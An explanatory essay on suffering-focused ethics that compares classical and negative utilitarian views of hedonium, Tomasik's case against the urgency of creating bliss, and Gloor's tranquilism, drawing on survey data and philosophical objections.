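# Suffering-focused ethicists on hedonium, tranquilism and maximizing pleasure

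## What is hedonium, and why would anyone want to create it?

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The idea comes from utilitarianism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by how much good they do for everyone they affect. Some utilitarians hold that pleasure is the only good and suffering the only evil. If they are right, the best possible future might be one in which the planets and stars have been turned into hedonium, with no people, animals or cities left.

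Other writers take the far future just as seriously but reject that conclusion, because they think preventing suffering matters far more than creating bliss. Their position is called suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Brian Tomasik, who studied computer science and worked on Microsoft's search engine, helped start the Foundational Research Institute in 2013. This think tank looks for ways to reduce suffering in the long-run future. It became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, and the EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik* page lists him among the center's advisers. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Lukas Gloor wrote the institute's main ethical statement, *The case for suffering-focused ethics* (2016). He also developed tranquilism,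 a theory that rates calm contentment as highly as intense pleasure, and wrote a paper with Kaj Sotala on futures that might be worse than extinction.

### Hedonium, utilitronium and dolorium

The EA Forum's *Hedonium* page traces the word to the researcher Carl Shulman, who used it in a 2012 blog essay, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described what efficient hedonium might look like if an AI had pleasure as its final goal. The AI might first make computronium, matter arranged for as much computation as possible, and then run digital minds on it in a state of euphoria. It would leave out whatever a mind can lack and still feel pleasure, such as memory, the senses, language and the ability to plan. It might simulate the remaining reward circuitry only coarsely, look up common calculations in a table, and let many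 minds share most of their machinery. Each saving would yield more pleasure from the same resources, and the result would have little in common with a happy person. All of this is speculation, and *Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, an EA Forum post, points out that nobody has even drawn up a blueprint.

Utilitronium seems to be the older word. LessWrong (2010), a forum for discussing rationality and AI, had a wiki page for it by June of that year. Many people use it as a synonym for hedonium, but it can also mean matter arranged to maximize whatever a utilitarian values. For a preference utilitarian, who thinks what matters is beings getting what they want, utilitronium would contain as many satisfied preferences as possible. In this broad sense, utilitronium need not feel anything. LessWrong's *Utilitronium* gives the example of a machine that values only paperclips, whose utilitronium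 would be paperclips. No uniform substance would be best for someone who values many different things.

Dolorium, the opposite of hedonium, is matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible. Shulman describes it as hardware "optimized to produce maximum pain per unit of energy," a phrase the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) quotes in a reply to him. Shulman asked whether a joule of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain, and he expected that it could.

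### The classical argument

Classical hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that an outcome's value is its total pleasure minus its total suffering, weighted equally. The argument from this view to creating hedonium has three steps.

The argument for hedonium starts with the claim that pleasure is good wherever it occurs. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette defends the underlying premise that pleasure is good in itself and pain is bad in itself. If the goodness lies in the feeling, it doesn't matter who has it. A guest on the Clearer Thinking podcast described the classical view as covering all sentient beings in all places and times. A slab of hedonium therefore counts too, provided it really feels pleasure.

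The next premise is that more pleasure is always better, no matter how much already exists. Adding one happy mind to a universe with a trillion of them improves it as much as adding the first to an empty universe. David Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, argues that a utilitarian may not discount the future at any rate noticeably above zero, so utilitarians would be obliged to pursue a feasible project of this kind even if it lay thousands of years off. The goal is to maximize total pleasure, and as Knutsson notes, the best hardware for that might not produce the most intense pleasure, since a larger number of milder pleasures could add up to more.

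Finally, resources should go where they yield the most. Human beings are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Much of what a brain and body do, such as digesting food, staying upright and remembering where things are, produces none, and the same energy would produce much more pleasure in Bostrom's pared-down minds. A utilitarian who buys the cheaper of two equally good medicines to treat more patients has the same kind of reason to prefer hedonium to happy people.

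The economist Philip Trammell (2019) qualifies this last step in *The potatium shockwave*. If each further improvement in an experience takes more resources than the one before, self-replicating robots might add more to the total by moving on to the next planet than by perfecting the one they are on, leaving behind many mediocre experiences. But if time is limited, expansion also has diminishing returns, and the robots would do better to bring each planet closer to the optimum. They keep converting planets in either case, so Trammell's point affects the quality of the experiences more than the scale of the conversion.

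Pearce describes a "utilitronium shockwave", in which self-replicating probes spread at close to the speed of light and convert the Galaxy, then its neighbours, then the local supercluster, until the expansion of the universe puts everything else out of reach. He thinks the early utilitarians' theory implies this once the technology exists, though they were writing for legislators and had nothing like it in mind. The matter within reach includes every human and animal, and Pearce suggests a compromise in which the shockwave spares the region where people live. He guesses that most people would then object no more than they would to the conversion of an anonymous rock on the far side of the moon.

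### Four ways to score a future

Suffering-focused writers disagree with classical utilitarians about how to add up pleasure and suffering. Let P be all the pleasure in a possible future and S all the suffering, with an empty universe at zero. Suppose a civilization has P = 300 and S = 10.

| View | Rule | Score when P = 300 and S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | P − S | 290 |
| Negative-leaning | P − kS, with k above 1 (here k = 20) | 100 |
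| Pure negative | −S | −10 |
| Lexical-threshold | No amount of P outweighs suffering beyond a certain severity | Depends on how severe the suffering is |

A classical utilitarian would consider this civilization very good. A negative-leaning utilitarian, who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering but gives severe suffering a very large finite weight k, would still prefer it to nothing if k is below 30. A pure negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, would prefer that it had never existed.

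On the lexical-threshold view, how much pleasure it takes to make up for the 10 units of suffering depends on what they consist of. Pleasure can make up for headaches and stubbed toes, but if the units include one minute inside a brazen bull (a hollow bronze statue in which the victim roasts to death), no amount of pleasure is enough. Tomasik gives this example in *Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism*, an essay he first wrote in 2013. The word "lexical" comes from the way a dictionary orders words, by first letter and then by second letter only when the first letters are the same.

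In that essay, Tomasik does not choose among the three negative views, and he thinks the choice makes little difference in practice. He writes that if he were negative-leaning, his k would be above 1,000,000. At exactly a million, the invented civilization scores −9,999,700. He also thinks a typical classical utilitarian would expect the human future to contain between one and ten times as much pleasure as pain, and certainly no more than a thousand times as much. With a weight of a million on pain, every future in that range has negative total value.

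The same formulas apply to hedonium. Suppose the civilization converts a dead star system and adds 1,000 units of pleasure with no suffering. The classical score rises by 1,000, and so does the negative-leaning score, whatever the value of k. The pure negative score stays at −10, so only the pure negative utilitarian thinks that hedonium created without suffering adds nothing. Now suppose the same project causes 60 units of suffering. The classical score still rises by 940, but with k = 20 the negative-leaning score falls by 200. Negative-leaning utilitarians therefore don't object to hedonium that involves no suffering, and they disagree with classical utilitarians about how much suffering is acceptable to create it.

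All of this makes the large assumption that pleasure and suffering come in the same units. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, objects that "suffering counts k times as much" has no clear meaning until somebody says how to compare units of the two. If moral importance sets the scale, then a unit of pleasure and a unit of suffering matter equally by definition, so k must equal 1. Tomasik answers by measuring both according to the judgments of a typical classical utilitarian and then applying his own weight. That gives k a meaning, but it relies on somebody else's opinion about the quantities.

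Knutsson raises the same worry about classical utilitarianism. He asks whether it takes more energy to produce a unit of fear or a unit of pride, and points out that nobody could answer without knowing what the units are. P − S requires a common scale just as P − kS does, so classical utilitarians cannot use the problem against their rivals without answering it themselves. The pure negative formula avoids this part of the problem because it does not subtract S from P, but it still has to add up different people's suffering.

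### Two different complaints about hedonium

Most people dislike the idea of hedonium on first hearing it, and their reason is usually not the one that Tomasik and Gloor give.

People who object to hedonium usually do so because they think bliss is a poor kind of good without lives that include friendship, finished projects and understanding. Contributors to LessWrong report that people who find hedonium undesirable cite this as evidence that human values do not all reduce to happiness. Pearce identifies a more personal worry about losing the self. If somebody turned my matter into undifferentiated bliss, the bliss would not seem to be mine. He is not convinced by this worry. He notes that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or makes them lose track of who they are, and asks why anyone should want a far greater ecstasy to stop.

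Gloor's objection to creating hedonium would also apply to creating happy beings whose lives contained more than pleasure. In *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics*, he imagines two planets, one empty and the other home to 1,000 miserable beings. A traveller with time to visit only one can either create 1,000,000 happy beings on the empty planet or give the 1,000 the means to live happily. Gloor expects that many people would help the 1,000, although the other trip would produce a thousand times as many happy beings. The million could have marriages, careers and literature, and the intuition would still be that nobody needs them to exist in the way that the miserable beings need help.

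Replacing hedonium with rich and varied lives in the proposal is therefore a quick way to find out what a person objects to. Someone who objected to bliss without lives will now be satisfied, and may want to fill the Galaxy with flourishing civilizations, while someone who thinks that creating new happiness is not morally pressing will still see no urgency. Knutsson and Magnus Vinding illustrate the second view in their introduction to suffering-focused ethics with a person whose life is already free of problems. To them, giving that person more intense pleasure does not seem urgent, and not doing so seems perfectly fine.

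This second complaint has stronger and weaker versions. Knutsson and Vinding find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake. In his essay, Gloor leaves room for people who also value happiness, and asks only that they give suffering priority. Someone who holds either position could accept that the pleasure in hedonium is real, and even that it is the most wonderful feeling in the universe, and still see no pressing reason to create any.

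### Pearce's paradise

Some people who put suffering first also want to create intense pleasure. Pearce, who has argued for the abolition of suffering since the 1990s, is one of them. In an interview with William Joy, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), he calls himself a negative utilitarian and says that preventing experience "below hedonic zero" is all that matters ethically. In the same answer he urges "paradise engineering", the use of genetic and other technology to give all sentient life superhuman bliss. He told the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2023) that ending suffering comes first and that paradise is "the icing on the cake".

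Unlike hedonium, the bliss Pearce wants would come in "gradients". Life would still have better and worse moments, and those differences would guide behaviour as pain and pleasure do now, but even the worst moment would feel wonderful. He thinks intelligence depends on such differences, and that a uniformly rewarded mind could neither think critically nor look after anything. Creatures motivated by gradients of bliss could keep their memories, values and attachments.

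Pearce, a negative utilitarian, justifies creating bliss by arguing that disappointment, boredom and even the faintest regret that life could have been better are forms of suffering, so eliminating them completely means making life superb. This argument works only up to a point, because once suffering reaches zero, adding more bliss cannot reduce it further. Pearce also accepts the label "lexical" negative utilitarian, by which he means that happiness breaks ties between futures with equal suffering. That gives him a reason to prefer a blissful painless world to a merely painless one, but it fits badly with his statement that preventing suffering is all that matters.

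His attitude to hedonium is equally mixed. In the interview with Joy, he says one advantage of negative utilitarianism over the classical kind is that it would never oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilization for the sake of a utilitronium shockwave. Yet he told the Blog of the APA that he would not hesitate to start such a shockwave if he got the chance. The two remarks are compatible. A shockwave launched today would end all the suffering in its path, and a negative utilitarian could want it for that reason alone, but that reason would not apply in a world that had already abolished suffering.

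## Why does Brian Tomasik think creating bliss is not urgent?

Pearce wants to create intense bliss once suffering is gone, but Tomasik would see no urgency about it even then. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (Tomasik, 2015) begins with necklacing, a method of killing that emerged in South Africa in the 1980s, in which the killers put a petrol-filled tyre around the victim and set it alight. Death could take twenty minutes. Tomasik feels strongly that no amount of happiness makes up for an experience like that.

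Tomasik thinks happiness could in principle be as strong as extreme suffering, but that preventing the suffering would still come first. This matters for hedonium, because if suffering took priority only for being the stronger feeling, engineers could respond by designing stronger pleasures.

### Equal strength, unequal weight

Tomasik accepts that in evolved animals the worst pains exceed the best pleasures. He adopts Shulman's explanation that one bad event can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while the best single event gains it little more than a chance at one pregnancy. A designed mind would have no such history, so he compares what pain and pleasure do inside a brain. Many of their effects are opposites. Pain makes a creature less likely to repeat an action and prompts it to escape, while pleasure makes it more likely to repeat the action and prompts it to stay. Hormones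 and other bodily changes are not such neat opposites, but they are probably not most of what makes suffering bad.

He also finds it plausible that some possible mind could sincerely rate a pleasure as equal to the pain of torture. The rating would have to reflect what was going on in that mind, so programming a computer to print "This experience is worth being tortured for" would not prove anything.

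It is less clear where pleasure begins. Tomasik discusses a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1. If "hedonic zero", the point at which an experience is neither good nor bad, is 0.5, then rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 cancel out. If it is 1, both rewards count as suffering, with a total of −1. If it is 0, both count as pleasure, with a total of +1. The program's behaviour doesn't show which zero point is right, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves its choices unchanged, at least among options that last equally long. Anyone who built hedonium out of agents this simple would therefore have to decide by convention whether the agents were feeling pleasure or suffering.

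### The button

Suppose you are alone in an empty room with a button. Pressing it will create three person-like minds, one in torture and two in bliss, with the bliss as close as possible to a mirror image of the torture. You will have no way to help the tortured one. A classical utilitarian should press the button, since two units of bliss outweigh one of torture. Tomasik finds it obvious that you should not, and suspects at least half of people would agree.

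People may refuse the trade only because they can't imagine happiness as strong as torture. Tomasik suggests comparing milder feelings that they can imagine, such as one person's terror under interrogation and two people's joy as they kiss after a long separation. He expects many people to refuse even then, though he concedes that the terror is probably still stronger than the joy. Milder examples are also further from the cases he cares about most, since he has little objection to someone accepting a small pain for a later pleasure.

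People may also dislike the unfairness of making one mind suffer for the happiness of two others. Tomasik suspects that more of them would press the button if it created a single person who alternated between an hour of torture and two hours of bliss. He doesn't think this makes the trade any better, because he cares about the person-moment, a person as she is at one moment, considered apart from her earlier and later selves. The person-moment in torture wants not to exist, and bliss an hour later does nothing for her.

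People may also refuse to press the button because they would feel uncomfortable having caused the torture themselves. If the three minds already existed and the button would make them vanish, fewer people might choose nonexistence. Tomasik replies that most future suffering will probably come from humans actively spreading computing power through the galaxy, so a button that creates minds is the better comparison. That may be true, but it leaves open whether people refuse because the outcome is bad or because they don't want to cause it.

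### What people say when asked

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Althaus worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which helped fund the research. In three experiments, participants imagined a world in which some people were happy and the rest unhappy. They then gave the percentage of people who would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its nonexistence.

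| Happy people feel | Unhappy people feel | Average share who must be happy |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness, like falling in love | Extreme misery, like torture | 76% |
| The best bliss imaginable | The worst suffering imaginable | 72% |
| Very mild happiness | The worst suffering imaginable | 82% |
| The best bliss imaginable | Very mild unhappiness | 62% |
| Very mild happiness | Very mild unhappiness | 65% |
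| Mild happiness | Mild unhappiness of exactly equal intensity | 62% |

Tomasik's button creates a population that is 67% happy. By these averages, that share is too low when the misery is extreme but high enough when both feelings are mild. Individual answers varied a good deal, however. When the researchers specified that the two feelings were equally intense, the most common answer was 51%, which is what a classical utilitarian would say.

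The same figures count against the idea that nothing can outweigh extreme suffering. On average, participants accepted a world in which 28% of people endured the worst suffering imaginable if everyone else had the best bliss imaginable. They even let very mild happiness outweigh the worst suffering at a ratio of less than five to one. I doubt that anyone answering an online survey understands well what those words describe, so these numbers are weak evidence for either side.

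In two other experiments, by contrast, people judged adding a happy person to be about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people how much better or worse a world of a million neutral people would become with one more person in it. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, an extremely happy newcomer scored 5.06 and an extremely unhappy one 3.08. Another 369 people gave similarly symmetrical answers, whether the world started out empty or already held ten billion people.

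The philosopher William MacAskill cites this symmetry in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in a chapter on whether it is good to make happy people. Vinding thinks the study as a whole favours an asymmetry. He points to the percentages in the table and to another of the study's experiments, which the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* discusses at length. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Their preference for the smaller of two unhappy populations, however, grew stronger as the numbers rose. Both men describe the results accurately, but they draw on different experiments, MacAskill on those about one extra life and Vinding on those about whole populations.

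People give much more lopsided answers when asked about pressing a button. Caviola and colleagues describe an early pilot in which pressing it would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 participants refused, and 13 said no number of beneficiaries would change their minds. In a later pilot with 172 people, which the Center for Reducing Suffering also reports, the button would create a new world, and the median participant wanted about 100 happy people for each one who suffered. In 2015, Tomasik asked 99 people how many extra happy years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering, and about 45% said no number would.

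So he is probably right that at least half of people would not press his button. But people often refuse to bring about an outcome they consider better. Many would not push a man off a bridge to save five others, although they agree that five deaths are worse than one.

The wording of the questions may also have produced some of the asymmetry. In one of two expert evaluations of the study summarized by David Reinstein, Stijn Bruers points out that participants had to say when a world became "overall positive". He would also ask when it became "overall negative". If participants wanted a clear majority of unhappy people before calling a world negative, they would be weighing happiness and suffering equally after all.

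### Asking the person in pain

Ord objects that someone who gives suffering extra weight imposes his own tastes on other people. Feeding people mushrooms isn't bad for them just because the cook dislikes mushrooms. By the same reasoning, Ord argues, we should measure how bad an experience is on the scale of whoever has it.

Tomasik accepts this demand and asks which scale meets it. In the worst agony, a person might give up all future pleasure to make the pain stop. The same person might have agreed to the agony beforehand for a large enough reward. But the calm person who makes that bargain isn't the person-moment who suffers the agony, and people who have come through torture may no longer remember how bad it was. Tomasik concludes that no impartial standpoint exists for judging such a trade, and he takes the side of the person in agony.

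He develops this into consent-based negative utilitarianism. Happiness can outweigh a person's suffering only if she would agree at every moment of it to continue for the sake of something she will value later. If at any moment she would give up anything to make it stop, nothing can outweigh it. Happiness can therefore outweigh the pain of a sore runner who wants to finish the race, but not the suffering of a victim of necklacing.

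This also lets Tomasik answer Ord's second objection, that a threshold implies "a very strange discontinuity". Of two almost identical pains, the slightly worse one would be infinitely worse. Tomasik says the break comes naturally at the intensity where the sufferer would press "Stop" instead of "Continue". This locates the threshold but does not explain why a tiny increase in pain, just enough to change someone's choice, should make an infinite moral difference.

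Small pains are also a problem for the consent test. Someone who gets a pinprick so that others can enjoy paradise has no selfish reason to agree to it. Taken literally, the test rules out paradise if it requires even one pinprick. Tomasik considers asking instead whether the person would agree if she were going to experience all the world's later pleasures and pains herself. Most people would then accept the pinprick and refuse the torture. He admits that the idea of one brain having every creature's experiences is not quite coherent.

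Elliot Olds suggested to Tomasik a version that is more favorable to bargains. Suppose that someone being tortured could choose either never to have existed or to go back, with her memory reset, to the moment before she agreed to the torture. If she went back, she would agree again, because her brain would be in the same state as before. If she still preferred going back, she would arguably be endorsing the bargain even while in agony. Tomasik expects that he would choose nonexistence.

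Several readers put a harder case to Tomasik, that of a pleasure so intense that anyone feeling it would accept any amount of later suffering to make it last. They asked why one person-moment in ecstasy can't insist on a bargain if one in agony can veto it. Tomasik calls the resulting view consent-based positive utilitarianism and grants that it is valid. He prefers the negative version only because it fits his intuitions about what matters. The appeal to consent therefore cannot show that suffering has priority, because it depends on a prior decision about whose consent counts.

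### Can any suffering be beyond compensation?

Tomasik had earlier set out the difficulty more formally. Tomasik (2013), in *Am I NLU or NU?*, asks whether he is a negative-leaning or a negative utilitarian, and finds that he holds four beliefs that cannot all be true:

1. Twice as much of an experience, in duration or in number of minds, is twice as good or twice as bad.
2. For any pain there is a slightly milder one that would be worse in total if there were enough of it.
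3. Happiness can make up for small pains such as nausea.
4. No amount of happiness could make up for a day in hell, by which he means something like drowning in lava while still able to feel it.

Tomasik believes that no amount of happiness can make up for a day in hell, but this conflicts with his other beliefs. If hell is lava at 1,000 degrees, then some number of days at 999.9 degrees, say ten, would be worse than one day there, and a hundred days at 999.8 degrees would be worse again. After enough of these steps, the day in hell is less bad than some enormous but finite amount of mild discomfort. Happiness can make up for one mild discomfort, so enough happiness can make up for all of them, and therefore for the day in hell. Tomasik refuses to give up his belief about hell and could not decide which of the others to drop.

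In *The weight of suffering* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen derives the fourth belief from two main premises and some structural principles. The first premise is that some lives are so terrible that no number of mildly bad lives would be worse. The second is that enough mildly bad lives can cancel the value of any happy population. Adding enough mildly bad lives to a happy population of any size would therefore make the whole worse than nothing. Replacing those mildly bad lives with the terrible ones would not improve it, so no happy population could make up for the terrible lives.

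Utilitarians can avoid this problem by denying that any lives are so terrible that no number of mildly bad lives could be worse. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes a similar position, that enough people each getting a speck of dust in the eye is worse than one person being tortured for decades. If so, it is hard to see why enough mildly bad lives could not be worse than the terrible ones.

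Defenders of a threshold sometimes reply that the break need not be sudden. The happiness required to make up for a pain could grow without limit as the pain approaches the threshold. This makes the view look less arbitrary, but it doesn't answer Ord's objection. A finite amount of happiness could still make up for a pain just below the threshold, so a trillion people suffering it would matter less than one person suffering something barely worse. The view also has an awkward consequence for decisions under risk. If no good can make up for one case of suffering beyond the threshold, then even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it seems to rule out an otherwise certain paradise.

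Some defenders ask instead what a perfectly rational and selfish being would choose if it were going to live through every life in a possible future. They expect it to refuse seventy years of the worst torture, no matter what came afterwards. People's actual preferences differ, though. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) reports that Ord would accept a day of torture for ten years of happy life. Tomasik would vehemently refuse that trade, but he might let someone else make it after careful thought, perhaps including a sample of the torture.

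Giving severe suffering a very large but finite weight avoids the infinite jump and still requires an extremely large benefit to justify such trades. For that reason, the negative-leaning view seems to me easier to defend, even if it doesn't capture Tomasik's feeling that nothing could ever be enough.

### Paperclips and ready-made satisfaction

Apart from these thresholds, Tomasik questions whether new happiness is worth creating at all. People who crave pleasure suffer when they don't get it, so giving it to them prevents suffering, but people who never exist miss nothing. He feels no duty to create people just because they would be glad to exist, as he feels no duty to fill the universe with paperclips just because a being that cared only about paperclips would be glad. He sees no morally relevant difference between a desire for pleasure and a desire for paperclips, apart from the prejudices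 of whoever is judging.

A classical utilitarian will answer that pleasure feels good, while paperclips involve no feeling at all, so the comparison is unlikely to persuade someone who already accepts Rawlette's premise that pleasure is good in itself. It works better against the narrower argument that we should create happy people because they would thank us.

In a later addition to the essay, Tomasik says he sometimes feels it would be "cool" to create new minds with meaningful and wonderful experiences, and that this would be great if it carried no risk. It still doesn't strike him as urgent, because the universe will be fine without those experiences, while someone in torment is not fine. The essay never mentions hedonium, but his 2013 post discusses a similar idea. He calls it "great" to create massive computing power for simulating pleasure, but objects that someone might use part of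 it to simulate hells.

Tomasik makes a related point in his essay on preferences. A preference utilitarian who values having satisfied preferences would think it good to create new preferences, so long as they are satisfied. In an example inspired by Gloor, Tomasik says that on this view we could improve the world by making everyone want 2 + 2 to equal 4. Everyone would gain a satisfied preference, but nobody's life would be any better. Utilitronium for this kind of utilitarian could consist of minds that only want arithmetic to be true.

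The alternative is to value what people want. On this view, if a child wants to be warm, the aim is to warm the child, and creating extra children who want warmth and already have it achieves nothing. The philosopher Christoph Fehige calls his version anti-frustrationism. He holds that we ought to satisfy those who have preferences, but that we have "no obligations to make satisfied preferrers".

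This does not rule out hedonium altogether. Some living people want the future to contain vast amounts of happiness, and a theory that counts people's preferences must include theirs, so Tomasik is willing to make some concessions to them. Future beings' preferences are harder to count, because our choices determine which beings will exist and what they will want. He proposes judging each option by the combined preferences of everyone who would exist if we took it. But if we filled the universe with minds that were delighted to exist, they would presumably approve of having been created, so this rule may support creating them after all.

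### Did evolution bias the judgment?

Shulman's explanation of why pain is so strong in animals also suggests an objection to Tomasik. If evolution made our pains stronger than our pleasures, it may also have made us overrate the importance of suffering. A being that had felt the greatest possible pleasures might weigh pleasure and suffering equally.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Vinding answers that some people still prioritize suffering when they compare a mild pain with a much more intense pleasure. He adds that most of us are as far from having felt the worst pain as from having felt the greatest pleasure, so inexperience may mislead us in either direction. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks evolution gave us an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to keep living. This could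 create the opposite bias, making us too willing to believe that happiness makes up for suffering.

These replies weaken the objection but don't refute it. The introspective reports come largely from people who already hold suffering-focused views. Existence bias better explains why I cling to my own life than why I would create strangers.

Tomasik admits that his priorities probably have a biological cause. If he had grown up in a world where pains were moderate and five seconds of the best pleasure outweighed a lifetime of pain, he might have cared more about pleasure. He does not think this is a reason to change his mind because, as a moral anti-realist, he believes there are no moral facts that could make his intuitions wrong. "There is no right answer," he writes, only intuitions that differ and sometimes conflict. For the same reason, he does not think people are mistaken if they are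 as horrified by the failure to create astronomical numbers of happy lives as he is by torture.

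## Why does tranquilism rate calm contentment as highly as intense bliss?

Gloor (2017) holds in *Tranquilism* that an experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if it contains no craving for change. An hour of quiet contentment and an hour of ecstasy can therefore both be perfect. Any craving makes an experience worse, and the stronger the craving, the worse the experience. Tomasik accepts that a pleasure could be as strong as the pain of torture but gives it less weight, whereas Gloor denies that experiences have a positive side to weigh.

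Gloor published the paper as a draft that he planned to improve and submit to a philosophy journal. It deals only with how good an experience is for a person while she is having it. Tranquilism is therefore only one part of a moral view, and someone who accepts it can still care about achievements, autonomy or what people want to do with their lives.

The idea has roots in the Buddhist teaching that desire is suffering and that contentment is among the best states a mind can be in. It also goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who described the goal of life as *ataraxia*, an untroubled mind. He considered freedom from pain and fear the highest pleasure. Scholars call this static pleasure, as opposed to kinetic pleasure, such as the enjoyment of eating tasty food.

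Epicurus ranked static pleasure highest, but Knutsson (2019) finds that experts disagree even about what the distinction between static and kinetic pleasure means. Some think Epicurus meant two kinds of pleasure, while others think he meant a single feeling that arises in two kinds of circumstances. Knutsson suggests that kinetic pleasures come mixed with stress or dissatisfaction, and that apparent exceptions, such as listening to music or gardening, are really static pleasures. This preserves the ranking by reclassifying the cases that seem to contradict it. Gloor instead relies on an account of what moves people to act.

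### Cravings, preferences and plans

Gloor defines a craving as a consciously felt need to change something about the present experience. It can begin when a person thinks of something absent, such as a cigarette for a smoker or a cold drink on a hot day. Attention to something present and unwelcome can also start one, whether it is an uncomfortable shoe or agony that the person is desperate to end.

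Cravings differ from preferences, which are your goals, or the choices you would make if you knew all your options. You keep your preferences while you are fast asleep, and you can be unsure whether the world has satisfied them. A craving exists only while you feel it, and it is unsatisfied the whole time. Suppose you are at work and long to be at the beach. A minute later a colleague starts an enjoyable conversation and you forget about the beach. You never got there, but nothing is wrong any more, so Gloor concludes that the problem was the craving itself.

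People also want things because they have thought about their goals. Gloor calls these wants reflection-based desires, and his examples include wanting to eat healthily or get a university degree. Such desires need not make the present moment any worse. A perfectly contented person can intend to start a degree in the autumn and work towards it without first becoming discontented.

### From what moves us to what matters

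Gloor argues that people who act on impulse are trying to escape a present discomfort. Someone with a headache might watch Netflix or go to bed early, and someone who craves getting drunk but thinks it a bad idea might talk to people instead. Gloor says that such distractions, or sleep, tempt us as much as the pleasure we originally craved. This makes more sense if we only want the craving to stop than if the pleasure itself attracts us.

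Pleasure is very good at stopping cravings because it takes up our attention, displacing the itches, worries and boredom that fill most of the day. Under tranquilism, pleasure is valuable for this relief, as a painkiller is, so once no craving remains, more pleasure adds no value.

The argument is weakest where it infers what is good for us from what motivates us. Even if only discomfort made us act, other things might still be good for us. Someone may feel no urge to go to a concert and still be much better off for having gone.

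Gloor's main example is meant to make the step more attractive. Suppose it is three in the morning and you are half asleep in a warm bed, with no reason to get up. You learn that the most intense pleasure of your life is available nearby. You would have to walk through the cold for a minute, the pleasure would last two hours, and you would remember none of it when you next woke up. You might go because you want your life to contain a lot of pleasure, or because imagining it makes you crave it. If neither applies, Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is what makes experiences good, should say that you are passing up something enormously valuable.

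I find it easy to share Gloor's reaction, but it does not establish much. People stay in bed even when they know they would enjoy a party. It can also be fine to turn down a real benefit, as when someone never gets round to spending a gift voucher. The example is better evidence that nobody has to chase pleasure than that two hours of ecstasy would be no better than lying in bed.

People with pain asymbolia say they feel pain but are not bothered by it. If there is no reason to relieve pain that a person has no wish to end, then ordinary pain is bad because of the craving for it to stop. This supports tranquilism's account of suffering, though a hedonist can reply that these patients have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. The condition also provides no evidence about whether pleasure is good.

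Gloor doesn't deny that most people enjoy eating pizza more than eating potatoes, but he argues that they are comparing the two meals from outside. Someone absorbed in a plate of potatoes, with no thought of anything richer, finds nothing wrong with the experience while it lasts. Critics made a similar argument against John Stuart Mill, who thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. They answered that the fool doesn't notice anything missing. But Mill was pointing to an understanding that the fool lacks, whereas the pizza feels better to the person eating it, and how an experience feels is what a theory of experience is supposed to assess.

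### An hour of bliss, an hour of calm

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Gloor gives no units and says only that stronger cravings are worse. In this example, the hedonist counts craving as displeasure and subtracts it from pleasure.

| One hour of | Pleasure | Craving | Hedonist score | Tranquilist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Calm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
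| A fine dinner with a nagging wish for more | 6 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Dreamless sleep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hedonist rates the dinner three points above the hour of calm, while a tranquilist rates it two points below. If the chef doubled the pleasure of the meal and the guest still wanted more, the dinner's hedonist score would rise to 10 and its tranquilist score would stay at −2. To improve the evening by tranquilist standards, someone would have to remove the guest's wish for more, which a good conversation might do as well as a second helping.

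Zero is the highest score on the tranquilist scale, so a score of zero doesn't mean a state is dull. Gloor's examples of contentment are deep meditation and flow, in which someone is so absorbed in music, work or a video game that time seems to pass quickly. People who have been in these states usually describe them very warmly.

Scoring dreamless sleep at zero requires a further assumption, because Gloor's definition ranks experiences and a dreamless sleeper isn't having one. Classical hedonists also need a separate value judgment to treat unconsciousness as equal to a neutral experience. Gloor ranks unconsciousness among the best states because nobody is there to find anything wrong, and he calls this a straightforward extension of the theory. But someone could accept everything he says about bliss and calm and still leave sleep without a score, or think it better to be calmly awake than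 unconscious.

Epicurus reached a similar conclusion about death, which he argued is nothing to us because while we exist death is absent, and once it comes we no longer exist. The usual objection is that death deprives people of good experiences they would have had. Gloor answers that if no experience is good in itself, there is nothing of that kind to lose. This answer makes Epicurus consistent, but it presupposes tranquilism, so it can't support that view.

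Knutsson (2023) published a conversation with Roger Thisdell, a meditation teacher who reports finding a faint disturbance in every experience he examines. Thisdell says it disappears completely only when meditation makes consciousness stop for a moment. If everyone's mind worked this way, and the disturbance counted as craving, the extension would rank unconsciousness above every experience anyone has ever had.

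Gloor does not conclude from tranquilism that killing contented people would be fine. They have goals for their own lives, and he thinks those goals can override what tranquilism implies, if only because people with different aims have reason to cooperate. Beings who don't exist yet have no goals to frustrate, so he thinks tranquilism matters most in decisions about whether to create someone. In those cases, it leads to much the same answer as Fehige's anti-frustrationism.

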